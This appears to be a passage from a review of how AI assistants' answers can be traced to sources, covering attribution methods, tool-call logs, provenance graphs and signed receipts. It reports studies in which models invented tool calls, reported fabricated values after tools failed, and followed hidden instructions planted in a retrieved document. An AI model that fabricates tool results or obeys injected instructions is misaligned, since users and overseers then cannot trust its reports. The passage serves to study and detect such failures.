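*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes parts of the context and measures how much less probable the model's original statement becomes. The aim is contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused a statement, whereas corroborative attribution finds sources that support it. Software can compute the statement's probability under any context without generating new text, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word.

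ContextCite splits the context into d sources, usually sentences, and keeps or drops each at random. Let vᵢ be 1 if source i stays and 0 if it goes, and let p be the resulting probability of the statement. The method fits a linear model to the log-odds of p, because log-odds have no upper or lower limit:

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight wᵢ is the score of source i. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many to zero, which suits the finding that a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one of the paper's examples, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

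Suppose the library assistant has three passages in its context: the annual report, a newspaper article with a provisional count, and a page of opening hours. The table gives invented probabilities for the statement "Loans rose 12%".

| Passages kept | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 95.3% | 3 |
| Article and opening hours | 11.9% | −2 |
| Report and opening hours | 88.1% | 2 |
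| Report and article | 95.3% | 3 |
| None | 4.7% | −3 |

Removing the report lowers the log-odds by 5, removing the article lowers them by 1, and removing the opening hours changes nothing. The weights are therefore 5, 1 and 0, and b is 3 − 6 = −3. With no passages the formula predicts −3, which matches the last row, so a linear model works here. (LASSO would shrink the weights slightly.)

It works less well if the newspaper prints the same final totals as the report. Either passage is then enough, so the log-odds are 3 with one or both and −3 with neither. Deleting one passage at a time leaves the log-odds at 3, so neither passage would seem to matter. ContextCite's random deletions sometimes remove both, which reveals their effect. An ordinary least-squares fit over all combinations gives each passage a weight of 3 and b = −1.5. But the formula predicts 4.5 with both passages, 1.5 with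 one and −1.5 with neither, so it is off by 1.5 every time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect problems in such cases and suggest leaving a few deletions out of the fit and using them to test it.

They also describe other weaknesses. If an answer states both totals before the percentage, the percentage follows from the model's own earlier sentence, so the report may get no credit for it. If the model learned the figure in training, all the weights may be close to zero, even for a report that fully supports the statement. This is intended, but it could confuse a user who expects a list of supporting sources.

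The method takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, although the deletions can run in parallel and checking further statements from the same answer adds little compute. It can expose a source that should have had no influence. When researchers hid instructions in a document and Llama-3-8B followed them, ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source in 90 of 91 cases.

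### Reading the model's internals

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a two-step method that uses the network's gradients instead of dozens of deletions.

The first step finds the words in the answer that depend on the retrieved documents. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, MIRAGE compares the model's probabilities at that position with and without the documents. In the library answer, "12" might be by far the most probable token with the documents, and "5" without them. MIRAGE selects tokens with an unusually large shift, by default more than one standard deviation above the average for the answer.

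The second step traces each selected token back to the documents. MIRAGE takes the difference between the probabilities of "12" and "5" and computes its gradient with respect to every token in the context, which measures how much a tiny change to that token would alter the difference. It keeps the tokens with the largest gradients, for instance the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them.

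This takes two forward passes (runs of the text through the network) and one backward pass for each selected token, so the amount of computation grows with the length of the answer and the context. It also requires the model's weights, so users of closed commercial models can't use it.

MIRAGE agreed with human annotators on 83% of judgements without calibration and 87% with it. The annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, so this agreement shows only that MIRAGE tends to find supporting documents, which may not be the ones the model used.

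An example in the paper has the same weakness. A model wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited a document that describes using the code to stop the siren after someone has set it off. MIRAGE found no source for the sentence, and Qi and colleagues count this as a success because the document doesn't support the sentence. But the model may well have taken the keypad and the code from that document and misread it. If so, the document influenced the answer, and a method that measures influence should have detected that.

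### What newer methods changed

Later methods have mostly reduced the computation the comparison needs or narrowed it to a smaller part of the text. Abbas and colleagues tested how well ten methods, not including MIRAGE, could tell whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. They mostly used their own reimplementations. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, so guessing would score 0.5. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages scored 0.79 on average when limited to the disputed number, and about 0.67 to 0.70 when averaged over the whole sentence. Removing individual passages scored about 0.6. ContextCite, which they ran as published on one model, scored 0.51.

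| Method | Extra cost | What it needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the fact | One new answer | Control over the passages | Only a model that used its memory resists the change |
| ContextCite | 32–256 forward passes | Probabilities for a given text | The effects of sources add up |
| MIRAGE | Two forward passes, plus a backward pass per selected token | The model's weights | Sensitivity to tiny changes reflects reliance |
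| Comparison at the disputed number | Two forward passes | Probabilities, and knowing which number is in doubt | A small shift means the model used its memory |

Deleting a passage and changing it are different tests of reliance, so ContextCite's low score doesn't show that it fails at its own task. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the disputed values without any passages, yet in 191 of these cases it gave the false value once the passages contained it. Deleting the passages would suggest that these answers came from memory, while editing them suggests that they came from the passages. When a fact is both in the model's memory and in the passages, either source would have been enough to produce the statement, and there may be no single answer as to which one did.

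Even the best of these signals mostly measures what the model had already learned. When Abbas and colleagues used it to flag suspicious citations, at most 45% of the flags were correct. The problem is harder with closed models because their developers do not expose the probabilities that the comparison requires.

### Citing during writing, afterwards or by exact position

A system can cite sources as it writes or add citations afterward. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) examines this difference. If the system searches for new pages after writing an answer, those pages can't have influenced the answer. In the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), about 18% of the methods that use external evidence look for it only after writing, while 58% retrieve it first.

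Citing while writing makes a faithful citation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Khan and Bhuyan's model, for example, wrote the Ledger answer and its citation in one pass. The choice of citation can also be arbitrary when several sources support the answer. *CITECHOICE* (2026) studies how the presentation of two documents that agree shifts citations from one to the other. If the library's report and a newspaper contain the same totals, a link to the newspaper isn't evidence that there was a good reason to choose it over the report.

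According to *C²-Cite* (2026), adding citations after an answer is written works with models that haven't been trained to cite and allows finer analysis, but requires a second round of computation. This approach is not always less faithful. ContextCite and MIRAGE also run on finished answers, but they try to identify which sources influenced the answer instead of searching for pages that agree with it.

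Some developer interfaces accept documents and return the positions of the first and last characters of each cited passage. Software can then copy the quotation from the document, so the model cannot misquote it. Like GopherCite's word-for-word constraint, this protects against invented quotations.

The guarantee covers only the quoted words. If the interface returns "53,984", the report contains that number, but the answer may not be based on it. Even if both totals are quoted, the model could have taken the percentage from another page and added the quotations afterwards. WebGPT wrote its answers from extracts it had already collected, so it could not have drawn directly on other pages, but it could still have drawn on the model's memory. An exact quotation can also come from the wrong document. After the planting, for example, the summary of the Batman cartoon did contain the exact words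 "Heath Ledger plays the".

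## What does a record of tool calls let a user see?

A citation, even with an exact quotation, covers only the end of a run. A user needs the runtime's record to find out which query the model sent, what text came back and what went into the code. For the library question, the record might look like this (the times, query and hash are invented).

| Time | Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
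| 10:02:05 | Model call | The user's question | A search query |
| 10:02:07 | Search | "town library annual report loans" | Ten addresses with titles |
| 10:02:09 | Model call | Question and search results | A request for the annual report |
| 10:02:11 | Fetch | The report's address | Text of the report, hash 7c1e…a94f |
| 10:02:15 | Model call | Everything so far | (53,984 − 48,200) / 48,200 |
| 10:02:16 | Code | The expression | 0.12 |
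| 10:02:18 | Model call | Everything so far | "12%", with a link |

No row in the log records the model reading the two figures. The runtime gives the model the whole report and gets back an expression containing two numbers. Both numbers also appear in the report, so they very probably came from there, but this is an inference from comparing two entries. If the log had a line such as "found 48,200 and 53,984", the model would have written it, not the runtime.

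### Hashes and stored pages

The hash in the fetch row is a short code that software computes from the text (64 characters with SHA-256, a common method). The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one digit gives a different one. If the library corrects its 2024 total, a user who downloads the report again and computes its hash will get a different code and know that the text has changed since the run.

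The user can't tell from the hash what changed. A new date in the footer alters the hash as much as a new total does, and many web pages differ on every visit because of adverts or timestamps. To see the change, the user needs a snapshot, a stored copy of the text. Hirsch and colleagues used such copies when they traced citation errors through three research systems. They took the pages from the systems' logs instead of downloading them again, which avoided paywalls and pages that had changed.

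The copy also has to match what the model received. In MS-Agent, one of the three systems, the model that summarises web pages gets at most 50,000 characters of each, so a snapshot of a longer page could contain a table that the model never received. In AI-Q, another of the systems, the search service returns page text along with its own summary of the top three results. Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 62% of the sentences they sampled from these summaries. A log that stored only the pages would leave out the summaries that introduced those mistakes.

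### The run as a graph

A log lists steps in order, but tracing a number back to its origin is easier if the entries are also explicitly linked. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard adopted long before models called tools, provides a vocabulary for these links. Its three core classes are entities, activities and agents. An entity is a piece of data or another thing. An activity, in the wording of Dublin Core, a body that maintains vocabularies for describing documents, "occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities". An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears responsibility for an activity or an entity.

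In the library run, the question, the query, the report's text, the expression, 0.12 and the answer are entities. The search, the fetch, the code run and the four model calls are activities. PROV links them with relations that point backwards in time, so a reader can start from the answer:

- "12%" *was generated by* the last model call, which *used* 0.12.
- 0.12 *was generated by* the code run, which *used* the expression.
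- The expression *was generated by* the third model call, which *used* the report's text.
- The report's text *was generated by* the fetch, which *used* an address from the search results.
- The search results *were generated by* the search, which *used* the query that the first model call wrote from the question.

The expression also *was derived from* the report's text, which is the inferred link described above. The model calls *were associated with* the assistant, and the report *was attributed to* the library. The graph should keep the library's report separate from the text fetched at 10:02, because the library can revise its report without changing the text that was fetched.

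The *used* relation is the graph's weak point because it doesn't show which inputs affected the output. The last model call used 0.12, the ten search results and everything else in the context, and the graph lists all of these as inputs.

### Records designed for model agents

Many developers already log their software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard that divides a run into timed operations called spans. It defines fields for a tool call's identifier, arguments and result, which are enough to fill the code row of the table. The parts that deal with language models are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has the status "Development", and the database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a span for retrieval. Such a trace would show that the code ran after the fetch, but it would not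 connect 53,984 in the code to 53,984 in the report.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds language models to PROV. Each model call becomes an activity that uses a prompt and a named model, with settings such as temperature, and generates a response. A tool run is a separate activity, linked to the model calls that informed it. To collect the data, a developer puts a one-line marker on each tool and sends model calls through a wrapper, which stores the prompt and response.

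One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For every layer, a physics simulation scores several control settings and a language model picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad decision can affect the rest of the print. An engineer who notices an odd decision at layer 2 can use the provenance graph to retrieve the prompt and response behind it, trace it back to the sensor data, and find every later layer it influenced.

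The evaluation consists of example queries on a workflow that imitates the planned one, because the live connection between sensors and simulation was unfinished. It doesn't measure how often such queries lead to the true cause, and the queries start from a decision that somebody has already found suspicious. One query is meant to retrieve the reasoning behind a decision, but it returns the explanation the model wrote, which may not describe how the model arrived at the decision.

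### Observed, inferred or stated

Wang and colleagues organise their survey around this difference. They call the full graph of a run its execution provenance. Evidence tracing is a reduced view of that graph, which keeps the links relevant to whether the evidence supports the claims and drops the links about what caused or preceded what. A run that opened the annual report at once and a run that reached it after twelve useless pages could have the same evidence view, so nobody could reconstruct either run from that view.

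Their graph has nine relations in four families. The library examples here are invented.

| Family | Relation | Library example | How it enters the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | The two totals justify "12%" | Judged later, or stated by the model |
| | Contradict | A newspaper gives a different total for 2024 | Judged later, or stated by the model |
| | Invalidate | A correction by the library makes "12%" unusable | Judged later, or stated by the model |
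| Content derivation | Derive | The code copies 53,984 from the report | Inferred later, or stated by the model |
| Causal dependence | Depend on | With another total in the report, the code would differ | Inferred, for example by changing the input and running again |
| | Trigger | A failed fetch leads to a second search | Observed if the runtime retries by rule, otherwise inferred |
| Procedural dependence | Use | A model call receives all ten search results | Observed by the runtime |
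| | Generate | The code run produces 0.12 | Observed by the runtime |
| | Update | A revised answer replaces the first one | Observed if the software keeps versions, otherwise inferred |

PROV has close or weaker equivalents for seven of these. It has none for *support* and *contradict*, because it describes how things came about and does not compare their content.

The last column matters most to a user. The runtime can observe that a page went into the context, but whether the page supports the answer is always a judgement. Wang and colleagues consider links stated by the model the weakest kind, including ordinary citations. They define a citation error as a support link that the model states and a judge rejects. The model's account of its own reasoning also counts as stated by the model, however carefully the runtime stores it.

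No level of detail in a log, even down to single tokens, will produce a *support* or *depend on* link. The survey therefore recommends that developers who want an auditable agent log whole steps and spend the rest of their budget on repeat runs with changed inputs and on people who judge support by fixed rules. This seems right as long as each logged step includes the complete tool result, because the judges could not assess support from an entry such as "fetched annual report" alone.

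Checking a finished graph is harder still, because several graphs of the same run may be defensible. If the newspaper and the annual report print the same totals, one annotator may link the answer to both and another only to the report. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting any graph from an agreed set, scoring links one at a time, or looking for the smallest graph that explains the output, but they don't choose among these options.

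They report three gaps. Few systems record detailed provenance and use it for several purposes, such as checking claims, blocking unsafe actions and finding faults. None of the 25 benchmark entries in their catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence to final answer. And they found few reports that the systems they reviewed protect the record from being altered afterwards.

All three are claims about absence, so they depend on how thorough the survey's search was. Wang and colleagues found the 71 works by following citations outwards from 15 starting papers, without a keyword search of databases. No second person independently coded the works. Seventeen are preprints without peer review, concentrated in the areas where the survey finds its sharpest gaps. The first gap also rests on a table that lists only each system's main purpose, which may make systems look more specialised than they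 are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and claim only that integration is "limited". The corpus consists of papers, preprints and standards, so it is poor evidence of what commercial assistants log internally.

### What a record can settle

A genuine and complete log of tool calls settles some disputes about an answer, such as whether the system ever retrieved a cited page. Hirsch and colleagues listed all the addresses retrieved in each log and discarded any citation that was not on the list. A log would also reduce the need to guess from a web archive whether a dead link once worked, because a fetch that returned text shows that the page existed at that moment.

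The log has to distinguish pages that the system opened from pages that it only found. AI-Q's orchestrator, the agent that writes its final report, can request a numbered list of sources with titles and addresses, and then cite a page based on its title alone.

A record can also show that a model had a source for a claim that the linked page doesn't support. In one of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, AI-Q wrote that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The linked press release confirmed the $1 billion but did not contain the percentage, so a reader who opened it would reasonably conclude that the model had made up the 0.5%. According to the log, the figure came from a LinkedIn post and a PwC article, which the system had not cited.

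The record doesn't show whether the source is right. A user who traces "12%" back to the two totals could still miss the footnote about e-book loans, because no entry marks it as important.

The record also doesn't show whether the model relied on the source or answered from memory, since it looks the same either way. It can only rule out reliance on the source, because the model can't have taken the figure from the report during the run if the report never entered the context.

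### Tracing an error to its step

Hirsch and colleagues mainly tested whether logs can show where an error entered. They started with sentences in the final reports that needed a citation but had none that supported them. For each sentence, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) searched everything the orchestrator had received and copied out any supporting passages. Software then checked that these passages appeared word for word in the orchestrator's input.

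If the passages did not support the sentence, the orchestrator had added something of its own. If they did, the judge removed the passages that had no citation and tested again, to see whether the sentence depended on unsourced notes. It then checked whether the orchestrator had dropped any citations the sentence needed. If the sentence passed every test, its error came from the supporting passage, so the method repeated the tests on the agent that had written that passage. It stopped at the first mistake or at an original web page.

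| System | Citation recall of final reports | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors traced to other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 15.2% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 0% |

The causes differed more than the shares suggest. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were unsupported content, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. In MS-Agent, 99% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations. Some of its reports cited the IDs of internal notes, which a reader can't open but someone with the log could trace to web pages. A developer would need to fix each system differently, and could not have worked out how from the low recall alone.

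The shares probably overstate the orchestrator's role, because the search starts with the last agent and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the link, the orchestrator gets the blame and the invented figure goes undetected. A false alarm by the judge has the same effect, since it also ends the search early.

The judge was also often wrong. It identified the same supporting passages as human annotators in 75% of the relevant cases, about as often as it agreed with them on the errors themselves. These checks covered only single steps in AI-Q. Hirsch and colleagues argue that this is enough because the longer traces use no further judgements, but mistakes at successive steps can still add up. The method looks good enough to tell a developer which component to examine first, but it would be too weak to tell a user what went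 wrong with one particular sentence.

### From an engineer's log to a user's evidence

Hirsch and colleagues could do this because all three systems are open source. They still had to write a separate adapter for each log format, and for AI-Q they also added code to produce the log.

The company that runs a commercial assistant's model and tools holds the full record of tool calls. OpenAI and Anthropic give developers the queries, web addresses and cited passages, but not a hash or a copy of the whole page as the model received it. Application developers then decide how much of this to show users, and may show only the links. In its own consumer products, the company that holds the full record also decides what users see.

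The value of a displayed list of steps depends on whether the runtime or the model produced it. A line such as "Searched for library loans" is an observation if the runtime generated it from the call, but another statement by the model if the model wrote it to summarize its work. Both kinds of line can look identical on the screen.

Companies have reasons to withhold records. Wang and colleagues point out that a log may contain confidential documents, passwords and personal details that the assistant stored in earlier conversations. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, the model's messages and its system instructions are "Opt-In", so a developer has to turn on recording for them. An engineer can often see which call failed without this text, but a user who wants to check a sentence usually needs it as evidence. Removing private passages before release helps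 protect privacy, but Wang and colleagues note that it can also remove the material a checker would need.

Long records are hard to use, even for engineers. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry stopped storing each message as a separate event because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search. A research agent that makes 100 tool calls, each returning 2,000 words, leaves 200,000 words of results, which few users would read to check one percentage.

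A graph can reduce the record to the part behind a single statement. For "12%", a user would need the two lines of the report with their column headings and footnotes, the expression, and its output, which would fit on half a page. But software has to pick those lines using the *derive* links, which the runtime can't observe. A wrong link could give the user a short, tidy extract from the wrong table.

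## How can a user know that the record is true?

A model can report a search that it never made. In the library example, it could write "I checked the annual report, and loans rose 12%" when the runtime had executed no calls. The runtime's log would be empty, but a user who sees only the answer, or a list of steps that the model wrote, couldn't tell. A user who gets the log still has to trust the company that keeps it, because the company could edit or invent entries.

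### Calls that never ran

How often models invent tool use depends heavily on the model and the software around it. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave 13 models simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. A run counted as fabricated if the answer asserted a result or action that required a tool, although no tool had returned anything. The share of fabricated runs was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 8–18% for seven other models, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are lower bounds, because the fixed rule used to identify fabricated runs missed roughly 30% of the cases that a judge model flagged. The judge model put the share for Gemini 2.0 Flash at 65.5%.

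Much of this came from the way the software read the model's output. The models wrote their calls as ordinary text, and often wrote a final answer directly below a call instead of stopping. The software checked for a final answer first, and when it found one, it ended the run without executing the call, so the user received the result the model had expected. This accounts for 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no call was executed.

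The rates describe only these models in this software. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of its runs with this software but in 93.5% with the structured calls that most developers now use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and Gurram withdrew several claims from earlier versions of the study after finding that the scoring had been unsound. The simulated tools probably don't explain the fabrication, because four OpenAI models fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones on the same 80 tasks.

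Invented results are hard to spot without the log. Three people judged a sample of runs against a short description of each task, and Gurram compared their majority verdict with an automatic check of the logged calls and results. The two disagreed on 18 runs. In eight of these, the people had accepted a plausible description of a tool's result when no tool had run. A crude text-matching score made this mistake more often. It passed 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, while the check against the log passed 5.6%.

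### Failed calls reported as results

A call can also run and return nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as what the balance of a particular account was. They forced the model to call the right tool and made every call fail. The model could then report the failure or give an answer that the tool had not supplied.

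The paper's main result covers Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 688 questions within the tool's stated purpose. When the system prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 97 responses (14.10%) were dishonest by the paper's definition. Nearly all of these gave a value that the tool had not supplied. In the others, the model refused to answer and cited a policy or missing ability unrelated to the failure.

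Whether the tool admitted the failure mattered most. When it returned an error status, no response was dishonest. When it returned the status "ok" with unusable content, the rate depended on the content:

| What the tool returned with status "ok" | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| The word "redacted" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | 14.0% |
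| No data | 8.1% |
| A reply that broke off too early | 3.5% |

The two highest rates are hard to interpret because Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when the model passes on the useless content, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!", and the paper doesn't report how many responses were of each kind. Users are far less likely to believe that answer than an invented balance of $4,182.30. An outdated figure is probably more dangerous than a garbled one because it looks normal.

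Dishonest responses fell from 97 to 6 of 688 (0.87%) when the prompt required the model to begin with a line stating whether retrieval had worked or failed, and listed what counts as a failure. Other instructions to check the result, which didn't require a status line, left the rate at 4.5% and 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs an explicit option other than answering. They examined the prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

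However, every call in the experiment failed, so a model that always wrote "failed" would have scored perfectly. The study doesn't show how often the new line would make a model reject good results. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same family, and one person checked 30 of them. The model also writes the status line itself, so the line is a useful warning but can't replace a record that the model has no part in writing.

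### A signed receipt for each call

A receipt is a signed entry showing that a given tool was called with given inputs and returned a given output. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that produces one for every call and compares the model's answer with it. In an example with an email search, it works like this:

1. The model requests a search for emails from Alice, and the runtime executes it. The search finds three.
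2. The runtime creates a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, a hash of the inputs, a hash of the raw output and the time. It adds the number of results and some facts from the output, such as the sender and subject of an email.
3. The runtime signs the receipt with HMAC-SHA256, a method that turns a message and a secret key into a short code. Without the key, nobody can produce the right code for a new message.
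4. The model receives the raw output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key.
5. The model writes its answer and labels each claim as tool output, an inference, a statement from an outside source and so on. It also names the receipt that it relies on.
6. A checking program looks up the receipt, recomputes the code and compares the claim with the stored count and facts.

If the model writes that Alice sent five emails, the number doesn't match the count in the receipt. If it writes that she sent none, the receipt contradicts it. If it names a receipt that doesn't exist, it has invented the call. For an inference such as "Alice seems stressed", the program only checks that there were emails from Alice, and labels the rest for the user as the model's interpretation. The categories come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge.

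Basu tested the system on 1,200 answers that each contained one of six types of error and 600 answers without errors. The system wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds per response.

| Error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" although the tool found something | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
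| Invented source | 78.4% |

These figures probably overstate how well the system would do in use. Basu created the errors by editing correct answers, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and simulated the tool outputs. Real mistakes may be subtler. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. The headline detection rate of 91% matches the average over the four languages tested, but the average over the six error types is 87%. Both breakdowns divide the same 1,200 answers into equal groups, so the averages should agree. The system also missed 5.8% of invented calls, which is odd because looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail.

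Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula covers only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. It leaves out the count and the extracted facts. With this formula, someone with access to the stored receipt could change the count from three to five and the signature would still match. Anyone with the raw output could check it against the output hash and recount the results, but the checking program relies on the stored count. Signing every field would fix this, and the working software may already do so.

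The signature did little in this test, because all six errors were in the model's answer and none involved an altered receipt. Comparing the answer with an unsigned log would have caught the same errors, as long as the model couldn't write to the log. A signature becomes important when someone, or an agent with access to the files, might change the log between the call and the check.

Receipts also suit some tools better than others. An email search returns separate fields for the sender and subject, so a program can extract facts by a fixed rule. The library's annual report is a long text with many numbers, and no simple rule would identify 48,200 and 53,984 as the loan totals. A receipt for that page could confirm which text the runtime fetched, but the program would have little to compare with "12%".

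### Who holds the key?

HMAC uses the same key to create signatures and to check them. If the company that runs the assistant keeps the key, users can't check signatures and have to accept the company's word. If it gives a user the key, the user can check them but could also forge new ones, so the receipts would not convince anyone else. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) therefore objects that Basu's receipts offer no protection if the company is dishonest or an attacker has taken over its systems.

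Public-key signatures solve part of this problem. The signer signs with a private key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check signatures but not to create them. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that controls agents' actions, requires such signatures and public keys that people can use offline. A user could then take a receipt to a court or an auditor, and the company could not plausibly deny having issued it. But the company could still have signed a false receipt.

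Figuera proposes that the service that receives the call should sign the record. Most schemes Figuera surveyed leave the signing key with the agent, its platform or a proxy that the operator runs. In Sello, Figuera's own protocol, the agent presents an access token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The service carries out the request, hashes the input and output, encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs it. It then adds the receipt to a public log that allows additions but no changes, and independent witnesses co-sign the log. The owner later finds the receipts using a code derived from the token.

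An operator can't forge such a receipt without the service's key, but it can avoid producing one by not making the call. A dishonest service can also sign whatever the operator wants. The biggest obstacle is that services have no reason to take part, as Figuera acknowledges. The design also relies on a token, which a public web page such as the library's doesn't require.

The public log also helps users detect deleted receipts. Suppose the assistant found a newspaper article with a different total for 2024, and someone later deleted the receipt for that page. All the remaining receipts would still be valid. If each receipt contains the hash of the one before it, deleting one from the middle breaks the chain, but removing the last few does not. Because the log keeps copies outside the company's control, a user can detect that those are missing too, provided that they reached the log.

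### Notaries, secure chips and proofs

A notarised web session could provide evidence about a page without any help from the website. An ordinary encrypted connection assures the runtime that it is talking to the library's server, but it doesn't produce evidence for others. The runtime and the server share the keys that protect the page in transit, so the runtime could write a false page and fake a convincing recording of the session. In protocols such as TLSNotary, a third party called the notary holds part of the key during the session, so the runtime can't forge the server's reply alone. The notary then signs a commitment to what the server sent, and the runtime can reveal the page, or only the relevant part of it, to a user. This takes more computation and data than a normal page visit, and the user has to trust that the notary and the runtime did not collude.

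Secure hardware can provide evidence about the runtime itself. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area and sign a hash of its code with a key that the manufacturer has certified. If the company publishes the runtime's code, a user can compare its hash with the signed one and confirm that this version handled the calls. The company then can't secretly use a runtime that invents results. The user still has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design, and researchers have broken several such designs. Someone also has to check the published code for mistakes, because a matching hash doesn't show that the code is correct.

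A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation followed certain steps without revealing its private inputs. For a language model, it could show that a particular model produced a particular answer without the company revealing the weights. Basu reports that one system needs minutes per query and that another is thousands of times slower than running the model. These figures are second-hand, and Basu favours a method that needs less computation. Basu also objects that a model can carry out every step of its computation correctly and still produce a false sentence. The proof also covers only the model's computation, so it can't show where the tool results came from.

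| Method | What it lets a user confirm | Whom the user has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-key signature | Nothing directly; the key holder can check for changes | The key holder | Very little computation |
| Public-key signature by the operator | The operator issued this receipt and nobody has changed it since | The operator | Managing and publishing keys |
| Public-key signature by the called service | The service vouches for this input and output | The service | Every service has to take part |
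| Notarised web session | This server sent this content | The notary | Slower connections and a third party |
| Secure hardware | This version of the runtime handled the call | The chip's manufacturer | Suitable chips and published code |
| Zero-knowledge proof | This model computed this answer from this input | No operator, if the proof system is sound | Minutes per query or more, according to Basu |

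For the library question, a notarised session would be the most useful addition, because the dispute would mainly be about what the report contained on the day the model read it. When a company runs its own assistant on its own database, it controls both the assistant and the data. A simple log may be enough for everyday errors, but an outside auditor would want a record the company could not rewrite.

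### Binding the sentence to the record

A valid citation and a valid log can still accompany an altered answer. Suppose someone changes the assistant's answer from "Loans rose 12%" to "Visits rose 12%". The link still leads to the real annual report, and the log still contains the calls that the runtime made. If neither the citation nor the log contains the sentence itself, both still pass their checks.

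In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a receipt that links a claim in an answer to its source and to the run that produced it. Each receipt contains the claim's position in the answer and a hash of its words. It also identifies the cited passage by document version, position, quotation and hash. Another hash covers all the steps of the run in order, through the answer itself. The software then hashes these parts together. If someone changes the sentence, replaces the source with a later version or moves the receipt to another run, at least one hash should no longer match.

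Checking the record detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions in a test of ten kinds, with 128 trials of each. The comparison with simpler records is more informative. When a receipt was attached to a different claim, a citation with a separate log revealed the change in 18% of cases, a citation and log with the same run number in 23%, and the combined record in 99%. Creating and checking the combined record took about two milliseconds per run.

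The combined record uses hashes without signatures, so anyone who could replace the whole file could also recompute every hash. Hu and colleagues say they trust the software that runs the agent and writes the log. To remove this assumption, they suggest adding a signed log, an authenticated source or secure hardware. Their method therefore complements the signing schemes, because a service's signature can show what the service returned, but the service doesn't receive the sentence that the model writes for the user.

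They also tested whether a valid receipt is a good sign that the source supports the claim. Human annotators had judged 384 pairs of claims and cited passages, half of them unsupported. Treating every valid receipt as proof of support meant accepting 180 of the 192 unsupported claims (93.75%). This is expected, because a receipt shows that a claim is linked to a passage, not that the passage supports it.

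### What a valid receipt proves

A valid receipt proves that the tool returned this output for these inputs, as far as the user trusts whoever signed it, but the inputs may still be wrong. In another part of the study of 13 models, after the model had written its first call, Gurram changed one input, for example from London to Manchester. Where the altered call ran without an error, seven models failed 67% of the tasks that they had solved without the change. If the tool looked up the weather in Manchester instead of London, the receipt would still be valid. A reader might not be able to detect the mistake from it, because Basu's and Figuera's receipts both record the inputs only as a hash, and the reader needs the inputs themselves to see which city the tool looked up.

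The tool can also be wrong. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites an incident in which an agent took a stored error page for real content and wrote a confident analysis of it. Signing the page would only have proved that the tool returned it. In the system where this happened, people reading the output were the first to notice 70% of the failures that produced no error message. Panthi and Abdelfattah built a program that learns regularities from normal results, such as prices always being positive, and warns the agent when a result breaks them. It detected about 80% of such faults in one test, but only 46% of faults that were modelled on real incidents and fell outside the regularities it had learned.

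Even when the inputs and the result are correct, the model's sentence about the result may not follow from it. A receipt for the library calculation shows that the code returned 0.12, but the model could still write "12% more residents borrowed books". Basu warns that labels based on receipts can create a false sense of security. In the system Basu describes, "Fully Verified" means the claims match the receipts, so someone who controls a tool could feed it false data and still get the label.

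## What does running a computation again show?

The user can often check a calculation without trusting whoever signed the receipt, by running the same code on the same inputs and seeing whether the result is 0.12.

### Why code repeats and text doesn't

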